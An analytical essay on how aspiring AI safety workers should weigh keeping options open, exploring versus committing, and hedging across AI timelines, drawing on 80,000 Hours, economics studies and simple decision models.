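80,000 Hours used to recommend flexibility far more strongly than it does now. Its *How important is keeping your options open?* rated flexibility at least as important as immediate impact for most effective altruists, and several times more important for some. Its older page on how to keep options open gives the example of someone who achieves 1 unit of impact every five years, or 8 over a 40-year career. If she has kept her options open and switches after five years to something twice as good, she achieves 15. If she doubles her impact every five years, she achieves 255.

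This example leaves out what people give up by staying flexible, and it assumes that the better option will turn up. Suppose the flexible path achieves only half as much in the first five years. Over ten years, it still gives 2.5 units instead of 2 if the better option is certain to appear, but the two paths tie if the chance is 50%. Over five years, the flexible path gives 0.5 units instead of 1. The estimate that something twice as good would appear came partly from asking researchers how much better the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would be in two years. Donors lose almost nothing when they redirect their money, but people lose more when they switch careers.

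The 2026 guide warns that "keep your options open" easily becomes an excuse for not thinking and leads people to generic, prestigious jobs where they stay too long. It tells those who are unsure to find out what suits them, or else to build the best transferable career capital they can. The older page also told people to commit to paths in which they could excel, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The biggest change is in the advice on consulting, which the older page presented as a good way to stay flexible and the guide treats as a default that people should question.

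Mihir Desai, a finance professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known criticism of keeping options open in *The Trouble with Optionality*, a 2017 article for The Harvard Crimson. Many students had told him they wanted to "maximize optionality". His typical example is someone who goes from Yale to McKinsey, then to Harvard Business School, Goldman Sachs and Blackstone. Each step is supposed to make it safer to take a risk later, but the person never takes it because they grow used to the salary and the clever colleagues. Desai argues that the years spent acquiring options also change what people want.

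He gives no data, and his claim that ten people get trapped for each one who finds the life of their dreams is rhetorical. He also concedes that some of these people may have disliked risk all along, in which case keeping their options open didn't make them that way. But his argument shows that the student's calculation assumes she will actually switch when the news is bad for her first choice.

With the 70% placement, waiting is worth 5 + 1.3*e*, where *e* is the chance that she would act on a result that pointed to research. This ranges from 5 if she would never act to 6.3 if she certainly would. If waiting reduces the payoff by a tenth, she needs to be at least 43% likely to act for the wait to be worthwhile. A person who has turned down two earlier chances to leave a comfortable job should probably estimate her own chance as lower than that.

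Rohan Shah, in *Optionality and Career Choice*, argues that students also overestimate how many options a generic job preserves. He relies on the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to choose one they have overestimated. Suppose two jobs are both really worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher of the two estimates will average 11, so the job that looks best will usually disappoint. Shah concludes that students should do the high-impact work they want to do now.

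The curse affects whichever job looks best, so it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A student who picks AI safety research for its estimated impact will tend to have overestimated that too, and impact may be even harder to estimate than future job prospects. Shah's preference for erring on the side of helping others is reasonable, but it is a separate argument. Before taking a job because it leads elsewhere, the student can check her estimate by looking up where the people who held that job five years ago work now, and counting how many made the move she has in mind.

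### Paying to keep doors open

Experimental evidence suggests that people give up too much to keep options open. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) reports four experiments using a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every mouse click earned a small random sum. Players had a fixed number of clicks, and moving to another room used one up. In the first experiment, all the doors stayed open for half the players. For the others, each unused door shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks, unless the player clicked on it to restore it.

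The first experiment had 157 players, who each had 100 clicks. Every room paid 3 cents a click on average, so players earned the most by picking one room and staying there. Players whose doors stayed open switched rooms 7.5 times on average and gave up 8% of their possible earnings. Those whose doors could vanish switched 16.7 times and gave up 14%. Some of the switching was sensible, since players didn't know what the rooms paid and had to look around.

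The second experiment, with 105 players, tested whether the difference arose because players didn't know what the rooms paid. Some players got a practice round, and others were told in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups still switched more when doors could vanish. Across the experiment, players with vanishing doors kept visiting their least-used room until about the 27th of their 50 clicks, while players whose doors stayed open did so until the 10th.

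A third experiment charged some of its 86 players an extra 3 cents for each switch. Those players switched somewhat less, but the threat of losing a door had much the same effect. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of switching. But their list of payoffs shows that these rooms paid an average of 10 cents a click, so the charge raised the cost by only about 30%, which makes the test weaker than their description suggests.

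The last experiment is the most informative about motives. Its 91 players chose among rooms that paid different amounts, and some could bring back a vanished door whenever they wanted. Those who could do this for free lost nothing by letting a door close, yet they still switched rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were avoiding the unpleasant experience of losing an option more than they were trying to stay flexible.

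The players were campus volunteers playing for a few cents a click. We can't infer from this how much people needlessly give up to keep career options open, since they have more time to think about careers and more to lose. The experiments also concern options that people already had, while Desai worries about people who keep acquiring new ones. Still, they give the student reason to be suspicious if an offer becomes more attractive just because its deadline is near.

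An option is worth holding only if she might use it. Before she defers the doctorate or spends her evenings on research to keep it open, she should be able to say what result from her first year in government would make her take it up. If she can't think of one, she can turn the place down and put that time into the policy job.

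## How long should a person explore, and what does commitment buy?

If the student takes the policy job, she will have to decide at the end of each year whether to stay or try something else. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Exploring means trying options to learn how good they are, and exploiting means sticking with the best one found so far.

The fewer working years a person has left, the less exploring is worth. Suppose she achieves 5 units a year in her present job. She could spend a year trying another, in which she would achieve only 3, with a one in five chance that it leads to work in which she would achieve 8 a year. If it doesn't, she goes back. She loses 2 units in the trial year and has an expected gain of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, in each year after it. If she has five years left at the start, the expected gain totals 2.4, which is more than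 she loses, so she should try the other job. If she has four, it totals 1.8, so she should stay.

### The 37% rule

The best-known rule for when to stop looking comes from a puzzle about hiring. In the version in Washington University in St. Louis' *The Secretary Problem and Academic Careers* (2026), a department chair interviews 100 applicants in random order and must make a final decision on each one before seeing the next. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the chair should reject the first 37% and then hire the first person who beats all of them.

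If the chair rejects a fraction *x* at the start, the rule succeeds when the best applicant comes later and the best applicant before her was in the rejected group. With a long list, the chance of this is −*x* ln *x*, which is highest when *x* is 1/e, or about 0.37. The chance of success is then also about 0.37, so even the best possible rule usually fails. In more than half of the failures, the best applicant was in the rejected group, so nobody later can beat her and the chair ends up with whoever comes last.

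Over a 40-year career, the rule would mean exploring for almost 15 years. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* explains why that is too long. The puzzle assumes that searching has no downside, and it counts only the best pick as a success, so the second-best job counts the same as the worst. It also doesn't allow returning to an earlier option, which people can often do in real careers. Being able to return is a reason to explore for longer, but 80,000 Hours thinks the other faults matter more, and suggests making exploration a top priority for 5–20% of a career, or two to eight years.

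The rule also needs a starting date, and a career doesn't have an obvious one. In a forum discussion about planning around AI timelines, one person who was moving into AI safety had a median estimate of 15 years until AI could kill everyone. Counting from that moment, the 37% rule allowed five or six years of exploration. Including the four years already spent working as a software engineer and learning about AI safety made the total 19 years, and left three for exploration. Including the computer science degree as well meant that eight of 23 years had passed, and left less than one. A good rule shouldn't give three different answers when the facts about the person's future are the same.

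### A model that counts every year

A better model adds up the value of every year of work. Suppose each new job takes a year to judge, and its quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After that year, the student can keep the job or draw another at random. A job with a quality of 0.7 is better than 70% of those she could get.

The way to solve this is backward induction, which starts from the last year and works towards the present. Let *v*(*n*) be the average quality per year that she can expect if she starts a new job with *n* years left. With one year left she gets an average job, so *v*(1) is 0.5. With more years, the first still gives her 0.5 on average. She then keeps the job if its quality is higher than *v*(*n* − 1), which is what she could expect from starting again. The better of a random draw and a fixed value *v* averages (1 + *v*²)/2, so

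*n* × *v*(*n*) = 1/2 + (*n* − 1) × (1 + *v*(*n* − 1)²)/2.

With two years left, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.625, or 1.125, so *v*(2) is 0.5625. This is the bar for someone who began a job with three years left and has just finished the first. Repeating the step gives the bar for any number of years left.

| Years left when she starts the job | Quality needed to stay after a year | Jobs she will try, on average | Average quality per year |
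|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 6.4 | 0.85 |

The standard for keeping a job falls as she has fewer years left, so a job good enough to keep this year will also be good enough next year. With 40 years left, she would spend an average of about 5.4 years in jobs she later leaves, which is within the range 80,000 Hours suggests. With three years left, she should keep any job that is at least slightly better than average.

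The 37% rule does badly here. If she followed it over ten years, she would leave the first three jobs and keep the next one that beats them all, for an expected total of about 6.0 units. The falling bar gives 7.4, and even trying three jobs and then returning to the best gives 6.75. Staying in the first job regardless of quality gives 5.

If she can always go back to an earlier job, she should stop looking once her best job so far is better than √*m*/(1 + √*m*), where *m* is the number of years left. This threshold is 0.75 with nine years left, compared with 0.73 in the table, so being able to return makes little difference.

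The same formula works when she doesn't know how long she has. If the window for useful work has a constant chance *h* of closing each year, she can replace *m* with 1/*h*. A 9.5% chance gives a bar of 0.76, and a 22% chance gives 0.68. Neither version depends on when she began exploring, which settles the puzzle about the clock: her past matters only through what it taught her about the jobs she could have.

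Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that a year is enough to judge a job. If it takes two years, a ten-year horizon allows only five trials, and the bar drops from 0.73 to 0.64. Research may well take that long to judge, because a beginner's first project can fail for reasons unrelated to her ability.

The second assumption is that the best job is only twice as good as the average one. 80,000 Hours believes that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others. If one job in ten were worth ten times as much as the rest, an ordinary job would be well below the average, and she should keep looking however few years she had left. She would have a 65% chance of finding an exceptional job in ten tries, but only a 27% chance in three. So someone who believes that careers differ hugely has a reason to keep exploring even on a short horizon, if she could get the exceptional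 jobs and would recognise one within a year.

### The same problem in marriage

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk that AI systems will take over the world, works through a similar search with a short horizon in *Should you marry her?* (2026). The essay is advice to men who can't decide whether to marry their girlfriends. They can commit now, leave and look for someone else, or wait and learn more.

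In her rough model, each doubling of the time two people have spent together gives them one more unit of information about whether they suit each other. She and her husband had spent about 2,000 hours together before they got engaged, which is 11 doublings from the first hour. Fifty years of marriage would add only four or five more. She concludes that after a couple of years there is little point in waiting unless a person can name what they expect to find out.

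By the same rule, the student would go through 11 doublings in her first year of full-time work, more than seven in the first month. This is a good argument for internships and short placements. But the doublings can't all be equally informative about a career. People can learn within a month that they dislike the daily work, but they usually need longer to learn whether their policy advice is any good.

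Cotra thinks a marriage that begins now has an expected length of about ten years, because of AI. Her median estimate for when AI will outperform the top human experts is five or six years away, but the average is longer because her distribution has a long tail. In a follow-up, *Til death or the Singularity*, she explains that her ten-year estimate accounts for both the chance that AI kills one of the couple and her view that marriage vows should lapse if technology changes human life beyond recognition. Someone planning a career can use a similar end point without sharing her view of marriage.

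Searching takes up a larger share of a short horizon. Setting AI aside, Cotra counts a normal lifespan as worth about 30 times the next year, so three years of looking for a new partner use up 10% of it. With a ten-year horizon, they use up 30%, and by the formula for break-even training, the next partner would have to be 10/7, or 1.43, times as good, if the years of searching are worth nothing in themselves. Searching also delays the gains from commitment. Cotra adds that a committed couple can invest in things that wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile, such as a house or a division of labour, and guesses that this could add 10% or more over a ten-year marriage.

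She admits to a conflict of interest, since she loves marriage and wishes she had married earlier. One reader would argue even more strongly for marrying early, because those who wait have to choose from the people who are left. Another would tell anyone under 25 to wait longer regardless of the calculation, since people change so much at that age. Both points apply to careers. Someone who waits too long may no longer be able to enter academia, while a 22-year-old's tastes in work may change as quickly as her tastes in partners. The comparison fails in one respect, because spouses promise to stay with each other and few employers make a similar promise.

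### What happens in real careers

Since Jovanovic's *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979), economists have treated jobs as things that people have to try. In Jovanovic's model, nobody knows beforehand how productive a worker will be in a particular job. The worker and the employer find out as the worker stays longer, and people leave when the match proves bad.

In Robert Miller's 1984 model of occupational choice, as the economist Aspen Gorry describes it, young workers should start with the riskier of two occupations that have the same expected return. For example, if a safe job is worth 0.5 units a year and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the safe job gives 5 units over ten years. Someone who tries the risky job first, and moves to the safe one if it goes badly, can expect 0.5 in the first year and an average of 6.75 over the next nine (9 if the risky job goes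 well, 4.5 if it doesn't), for a total of 7.25. Over two years the expected totals are 1.25 for starting with the risky job and 1 for the safe one, and over one year they are equal.

80,000 Hours similarly advises people to rank paths by how much good they would do if things went unusually well, try the top one, and move to the next if it isn't working out. It adds that they need a backup plan and should take more care in fields where a beginner's mistakes could set everyone back. According to Gorry, Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko objected in 1997 that people mostly learn by doing simple tasks first and then moving on to harder ones. If research and policy careers work this way, a student who goes straight for the most ambitious job may fail at it and learn very little about how she would do with more preparation.

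In practice, people often change jobs early in their careers. *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men* (Topel and Ward, 1988) followed 9,919 white American men through social security records from 1957 to 1972. Two-thirds of their new jobs ended within a year, and a typical man worked for seven employers in his first ten years. Moving to a new employer raised his pay by about 10% on average, and these moves accounted for about a third of his wage growth in that decade. Most of these men had not been to university, and people tend to move when they are offered more money, so someone who changed jobs at random shouldn't expect the same gain. But the records show that frequent early moves are compatible with a stable career later.

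A more rigorous test compares England, where students choose a subject before university, with Scotland, where most study several subjects for their first two years at university. In *Discovering One's Talent*, Malamud (2009) asked which country's graduates more often end up in an occupation unrelated to their degree. If university mainly teaches skills, the Scottish graduates should switch more, because they have less specialist training to lose. If it also teaches people what suits them, the English graduates should switch more, because more of them will have chosen the wrong subject.

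Among people who graduated in 1980, those with Scottish degrees were about 6 percentage points less likely to switch than those with English degrees, in a country where about 42% switched. Some students cross the border to study, and may do so because they are undecided, so Malamud based this estimate on where people had lived before university. Welsh students, who specialise as early as English ones, switched at the same rate as they did. He also found no difference between England and Scotland among graduate students, who specialise early in both. Two years of sampling subjects therefore seems to help people choose.

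It is less clear how much that is worth. Malamud (2007), *Breadth vs. Depth*, a companion study of wages, found that people who switched to an unrelated occupation started on lower pay, but their pay grew faster and the gap closed after several years. A bad first choice of subject is therefore a fairly small mistake financially for someone with 40 working years ahead. It matters more to someone who expects to have only ten, because the years of lower pay would be a large part of their career.

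The evidence that exploring leads to outstanding work comes from Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*. They studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a run of a person's most successful work, measured here by auction prices, film ratings and citations. They used machine learning to sort paintings and films by style, and citation networks to sort papers by topic, then measured how widely each person's work ranged across those styles or topics before and during the streak.

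Artists, directors and scientists explored more widely than usual before a hot streak and narrowed their focus once it began. Exploring and then focusing coincided with the start of a streak more often than expected by chance, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. Streaks were less likely than chance to start when people explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first. The topic scientists settled on was usually not the most recent, most cited or most popular one they had tried.

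These are associations, and success could be causing the focus. A painter whose new style sells has reason to paint more of it. The increases are also modest. If the baseline chance were 10%, a scientist's would rise to about 12%. The people studied did nearly all of their exploring within one profession, and they stayed in it long enough to leave a record. The evidence therefore supports a doctoral student trying several research topics before choosing one, but it has little bearing on whether she should leave research for government.

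### What commitment buys

In the model of random jobs, the only benefit of staying is that the student avoids a worse draw. Real jobs also improve with time. Liu and colleagues note that sticking to one area lets a person build expertise and a reputation for it. Coworkers learn how far they can trust her judgement, and a manager is more willing to give a two-year project to someone who will stay to the end. An organisation can also grow for as long as someone keeps running it, as Giving What We Can did. A founder who left after a year to try something else would have missed nearly all of that growth.

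Suppose we add to the model that each further year in a job makes the student 10% more effective than the year before, and that she loses the whole gain if she leaves. The minimum job quality that justifies staying then falls from 0.73 to 0.61 with nine years left, and from 0.64 to 0.56 with four years left. A job only a little better than average can be worth keeping if she keeps getting better at the work.

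Commitment may also make people happier with what they chose. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) reports experiments in which photography students picked prints to keep, and some could change their minds later. Those who could change their minds liked their prints less, though the students had expected it to make no difference. Most people in a further experiment still wanted that option.

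Gilbert and Ebert attribute the result to mental processes that normally make people more content with a decision after they make it, but that work less well while they can still change it. The effect could be weaker or stronger for careers, which matter far more than photographs. Someone who wants to do good may also grow fond of a job in which she achieves very little once she has shut off her alternatives, so her contentment is poor evidence that she chose well. The benefit Cotra sees in no longer wondering about other partners is easier to accept, because a person who reconsiders her career every week has less attention left for the work.

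### Do people quit too late?

People who quit their jobs differ from those who stay, so it is hard to tell from their experience whether quitting was a good idea. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, addressed this problem with a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The study has 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job.

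On important questions, such as jobs, relationships and moving house, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change, and they were happier six months later. From these two differences, Levitt estimated that making a change raised the happiness of people swayed by the coin by about 2.2 points out of 10. If people were good at such decisions, those who were truly undecided should have ended up about equally happy either way. He concludes that people are too cautious about change.

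The estimate for quitting a job is much less reliable. Heads raised the share who quit by only 7 percentage points, and the two groups' happiness differed by about 0.36 points. Dividing 0.36 by 0.07 gives a gain of 5.2 points for each person who quit because of the coin, which is too large to believe. The standard error is 2.3, and even that probably understates the uncertainty because the coin changed so few decisions. The estimate for going back to school, which is closer to the student's other offer, was almost exactly zero, give or take about 2.5 points.

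The participants were mostly young, educated men who followed Levitt's popular books and podcast, and many never answered the later surveys. Levitt compared participants' answers with reports from their friends and found no strong bias in the happiness estimates, although he thinks the estimate of the coin's influence on behaviour is exaggerated. The study measured happiness, which may have little to do with how much good a person's work does.

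80,000 Hours concludes from the study that anyone undecided about quitting should quit. That is reasonable for someone who has been undecided for months, has savings and could find other work. It doesn't apply to people who are fairly content and only curious about alternatives, since they wouldn't have tossed the coin in the study. The rule is also consistent with the experiment on photographs, because a person can be quicker to leave a job that is going badly and still, after choosing the next one, wait until a set date to reconsider it.

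### A problem, a skill and an employer

Committing to a career can involve several decisions, which the student can make at different times. She could commit to a problem, such as preventing AI takeover, to a skill, such as machine learning research or policy drafting, and to an employer.

These commitments differ in what she loses by leaving. If she moves from the government department to a think tank, she keeps her knowledge of how laws get written and most of her reputation among people who work on AI. If she moves from policy to research, she keeps her understanding of the problem but has to build most of the skill again. So part of the yearly gain in the model comes from each commitment, and she should be readier to give up an employer than a skill. With nine years left, she might hold employers to a bar near 0.73 and a skill that is still growing to one nearer 0.61.

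They also differ in how quickly she can learn whether she chose well. She may know within months that she has a bad manager. Finding out whether she has a talent for research can take a year or two. She won't learn much from either job about whether AI takeover is the right problem to work on, but she can keep reading and arguing about that in both.

This suggests that someone already convinced that the problem matters should commit to it first, choose a skill after one or two real trials, and stay open to changing employers for longest. Someone who doubts the problem should start with the skill, because machine learning and policy experience are useful for many other purposes. Founders usually can't choose the order, because starting an organisation commits them to a problem, a skill and an employer at once.

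The student also has to decide which job to try first. 80,000 Hours points out that graduate school can "reset" a person onto a standard path after a year or two of something unusual. That favours trying government first if she has ten years or more. If she expects to have three years, the model leaves room for about two jobs, and she should start with whichever she could already do well.

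## Should one person hedge between futures, or should the field do it?

After choosing a problem and a skill, the student could still prepare for several dates at once. She might spend half her week on rules that will matter only if transformative AI arrives by 2029, and the other half on international agreements that would take until the late 2030s. She would then be hedging, giving up some of what she could achieve in the scenario she favours to achieve more in the others. The field can also hedge, by having different people prepare for different dates, and it has much more to gain from this than she does.

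### Why a field gains by spreading out

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and each doubling of the number preparing for a scenario adds the same amount to the chance of success in it. This is the logarithmic assumption that Cotton-Barratt used. If *n* people prepare for an early arrival and *m* for a late one, the field achieves

*E* ln *n* + *L* ln *m*.

The weights of the early and late scenarios are *E* and *L*. Each is the scenario's probability multiplied by how much would be achieved in it by doubling the number of people preparing for it. If *n* people are preparing for the early scenario and *m* for the late one, one more person adds about *E*/*n* in the early scenario or *L*/*m* in the late one. The field gains by moving people to the scenario where they would add more, until *E*/*n* = *L*/*m*. The numbers of people are then in the same proportion as the weights. With weights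 of 60% and 40%, a field of 1,000 people should have 600 preparing for an early arrival and 400 for a late one.

Levin's leverage weights would be wrong for this formula because they are already higher for scenarios that few people work on, and dividing by *n* and *m* would count that twice.

The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If achieving twice as much in a scenario took four times as many people, the shares would be proportional to the squares of the weights, or about 692 people to 308. If returns didn't diminish at all, all 1,000 should prepare for the early arrival.

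### Why one person usually gains little

Suppose the weights are still 60% and 40%, but 700 people now prepare for an early arrival and 300 for a late one. One more person adds 0.6/700, or 0.00086, in the early scenario and 0.4/300, or 0.00133, in the late one. The student would do the most good by working entirely on the late scenario. If she split her time evenly, she would add only the average of the two, and she would probably become less expert at both. Her choice can't restore the balance, since that would take 100 people switching from the early scenario to the late one. If the field were already split 600 to 400, one more person would add the same in either scenario, and she should choose the work she would do better.

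A large funder is in a different position. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* reports that Coefficient Giving provides most of the funding given in the name of effective altruism. A funder that paid for 500 of the 1,000 jobs could close the gap by moving 100 of them, and after that it should spread its money.

But a field doesn't make decisions, so someone has to notice the gaps. In a talk also called *Doing good together*, Greaves argues that people need to coordinate but can do so without treating the group as an agent in its own right. 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", a name it takes from Cotton-Barratt. A person lists the best opportunities open to the community, works out how the community would ideally divide its people among them, and asks how she could move it closer to that division.

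Choosing jobs jointly can lead to a different choice from treating everyone else's job as fixed. Suppose a student and her friend could fill one policy job and one research job. The student would achieve 10 in policy and 8 in research, and her friend would achieve 9 in policy and 3 in research. Together they achieve 13 if the student takes the policy job and 17 if she takes the research job, so she should take the research job even though she is better at policy. But if her friend has already settled on research and won't switch, the student should choose policy.

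80,000 Hours also warns that if everyone stays flexible, the community ends up with many generalists and few experts. Its article *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* adds that some roles are useful only in combination, giving the example of a group with people to run events but nobody to publicise them. In AI safety, a method for testing models does more good if some officials know enough to require it, so the field can need researchers and officials in the right ratio even if it prepares for only one date.

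Specialists do run a risk when circumstances change. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) models how scientists move between research areas and argues that those with concentrated expertise commit to their area more strongly, so they are more likely to stay after their knowledge stops being useful. They can offset some of this risk by working with a wider range of people. The student could become an expert in one kind of policy and keep a few collaborators who work on something else, which would take much less of her time than learning a second profession.

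### Wanting your own work to count

The student may still want to hedge so that her own work is sure to achieve something. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that this desire can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

In one of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. Each can be sure of making a difference by choosing the safe project, but if both do, they save a net total of only 3.8 lives. If both take the risk, they save four lives for certain. Two students who prepare for opposite scenarios are in a similar position. One of them will probably have prepared for the wrong future, but someone will be ready either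 way.

Another of their examples involves only one person. Suppose AI is equally likely to come early or late. Without the student, the world would be worth 10 if AI comes early and 0 if it comes late. A hedged career would add 10 in both cases, so the world would be worth 20 or 10. A specialised career would add nothing if AI comes early and 21 if it comes late, so the world would be worth 10 or 21. The specialised career is better for the world, because both careers give an even chance of 10, but the other possible outcome is 21 instead of 20. Someone who hates the thought of having made no difference could still choose the hedge.

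Greaves and colleagues say that caring about one's own contribution is a different motive from benevolence, but they don't say it is wrong. There can also be practical reasons to hedge. If the student would get discouraged in a job that will probably achieve nothing, she will do it less well, and her estimates should reflect that.

### Planning for each date as if it were certain

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a 2023 LessWrong post, offers a simple rule for choosing what to specialise in. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value, and "~" means "roughly".) The post responded to newcomers who became convinced that AGI was near and dropped everything to work on it, often before they had the skills to contribute much.

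The rule has four steps:

1. Write down how likely you think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe if its date were right.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

The post's dates are only defaults, and in December 2026 most people would need to replace 2027 with a later year. The exercise is still useful because it makes a person plan seriously for dates she finds unlikely or unpleasant.

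The rule can miss the best plan, though. Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the early, middle and late dates, and is choosing among the four plans below. The rule's score for a plan counts only the scenario that plan is for, while the plan's full expected value counts all three.

| Plan | Early (30%) | Middle (40%) | Late (30%) | Rule's score | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
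| Early specialist | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Middle specialist | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Late specialist | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Versatile | 6 | 6 | 2 | never considered | 4.8 |

The rule selects the middle specialist, with a score of 3.2. The versatile plan has the highest expected value, but it isn't the best plan for any single date, so someone following the steps would never write it down.

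The post suggests blending the plans, but mainly for people who are averse to risk. In this example, even a person who doesn't mind risk should choose the versatile plan, because it achieves the most on average. If being versatile lowered its achievements to 5, 5 and 2, it would tie with the middle specialist at an average of 4.1, and if it achieved any less, she should specialise. So the rule works well for generating plans, but she should then add any that would do fairly well on several dates, and score every plan in every scenario.

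One commenter objected that the rule doesn't account for learning. Someone who plans as if she were certain of a date sees no value in evidence about other dates, or about how useful she would be if one of those dates turned out to be right. The post recommends revisiting plans often, but this won't help much if people learn nothing new while following them.

Another commenter suggested comparing policies that allow a switch, such as working on the early scenario and then changing course if AGI hasn't arrived. In the table, the early specialist is 1 unit behind the versatile plan. The two later scenarios have a combined probability of 70%, so switching would close the gap if it added an average of about 1.4 units (1/0.7) in those scenarios. That seems achievable for someone who learns transferable skills in the meantime, though the versatile plan might also improve if she could revise it.

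Others disputed the inputs. One thought that newcomers overestimate how long it takes to become useful, since a few people had contributed within their first year, although most of them already had a background in machine learning. Another pointed out that if everyone followed the rule into a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the meantime. The post also suggests considering what would happen if everyone used the rule. People with similar beliefs and skills would all pick the same plan, and its benefits would shrink as more people chose it. The student should therefore estimate the value of one more person following the plan, given what others are likely to do.

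### Is the field hedging or betting?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that governments, academics and civil society should do much more to hedge against transformative AI coming early, when people are least prepared. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against this, and may even be betting on an early date. He is unsure because it is hard to see everything they are working on, but he notices many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He would like the AI safety community to do more work that takes five years or longer.

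He doesn't want governments to swing from one extreme to the other either. He told Wiblin that they should prepare for an early arrival while also building treaties, institutions and technical approaches that may take many years.

Ord's two judgements together allow a defence of the community. *Effective altruism and free riding* suggests that people ask how the whole world would ideally divide its effort, then do the work that the world most neglects and that they are best placed to do. If nearly everyone else ignores early dates, a small community that concentrates on them makes the world's total effort more balanced.

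The formula for dividing the field also supports preparing for an early arrival, because newcomers would have less time to join. Suppose only today's 1,000 people will be ready for an early arrival, but another 9,000 will be ready for a late one. All of today's people should then prepare for the early scenario unless the late one has more than nine times its weight. Recruiting and slow, step-by-step research are exceptions because they benefit from starting now.

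Levin's weights also favour early work, and he isn't sure that the field's allocation is far from what they imply. A reader of the Forethought essay disagreed with Ord, arguing that the field hedges badly against an early arrival because it does too little to slow AI down and too much research that, however urgent, may not finish in time.

We can't settle this from the available headcounts. Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, about 600 on technical work and 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. In 2022, the figures were about 300 and 100, so the non-technical side has grown much faster. Organisations listed under interpretability had about 120 people, those that mainly evaluate AI models had about 100, and those working on agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies how goal-directed systems reason, had fewer than ten. Agent foundations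 will probably take longer than evaluations to produce useful results, which suggests that the technical side leans towards early dates. But the counts assign each organisation to a single topic and don't record which dates people are preparing for, which for an interpretability researcher could be 2028 or 2040.

The clearest fact about funding is how concentrated it is. When one funder pays for most of the work, its view of timelines affects the field's balance more than the views of hundreds of people choosing jobs. The student would learn more about the gaps by asking several organisations which roles they have failed to fill than by looking at the totals.

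### One organisation's bet

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had also advised on many others. It now thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that people had limited time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. It also thought that relatively few people had worked on the risks and that it could help more people do so.

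80,000 Hours kept its existing material on other problems online but stopped looking into careers unrelated to AI, with few exceptions. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

Some of its supporters objected. One commenter, Rockwell, would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, because newer projects couldn't soon replace a trusted adviser that covered many problems. Rockwell also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world would need its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be as effective as possible, including those who doubted the forecast. Another commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but thought that central organisations should not commit entirely to one cause. He cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined if the movement hadn't focused on the problem they cared about most.

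Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, said the organization had considered a separate website but still had to decide how to use its existing staff. Its website did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, accepted that the audience might shrink. She thought the change could still do more good overall because careers differ so much in impact, and that the urgency might attract new people, including older ones.

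The forecast behind the bet looks better now because many informed people have moved their predicted dates earlier, but that doesn't answer Rockwell's objection about the gap 80,000 Hours left. An organisation, like a person, can specialise safely if others do what it gives up. 80,000 Hours pointed to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and says it would welcome other career advisers. But it was the best-known adviser in the movement, so its choice shifted the overall balance far more than one person's could.

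80,000 Hours hasn't completely abandoned problems other than AI. Its website, which hosts *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* (updated September 2026), still lists factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. Its audience may also be widening. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) addresses members of the public who can't work on AI full-time, and argues that together they could have a larger effect than the AI companies.

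80,000 Hours said in the announcement that it would look for signs that the strategy was failing. A reader called untanglerfish wanted a firmer promise to return to the wider focus if investment in AI or progress on benchmarks fell below stated levels.

### When everyone follows the same advice

The formula for dividing people among dates also works for problems and research approaches. Suppose there are ten problems, and one has five times the weight of each of the others. With logarithmic returns, that problem should get 5/14 of the people, or about 36%, and each of the others about 7%. A person could therefore agree that AI is by far the most important problem and still want most people to work on something else. This gives her a reason to leave AI only if AI already has more than its share of people.

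AI also poses several different problems. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the movement should expand beyond traditional AI safety into neglected areas such as the welfare and character of AI systems and the danger that a few people will use AI to concentrate power. A field that spread its people evenly across dates could still neglect all of these areas.

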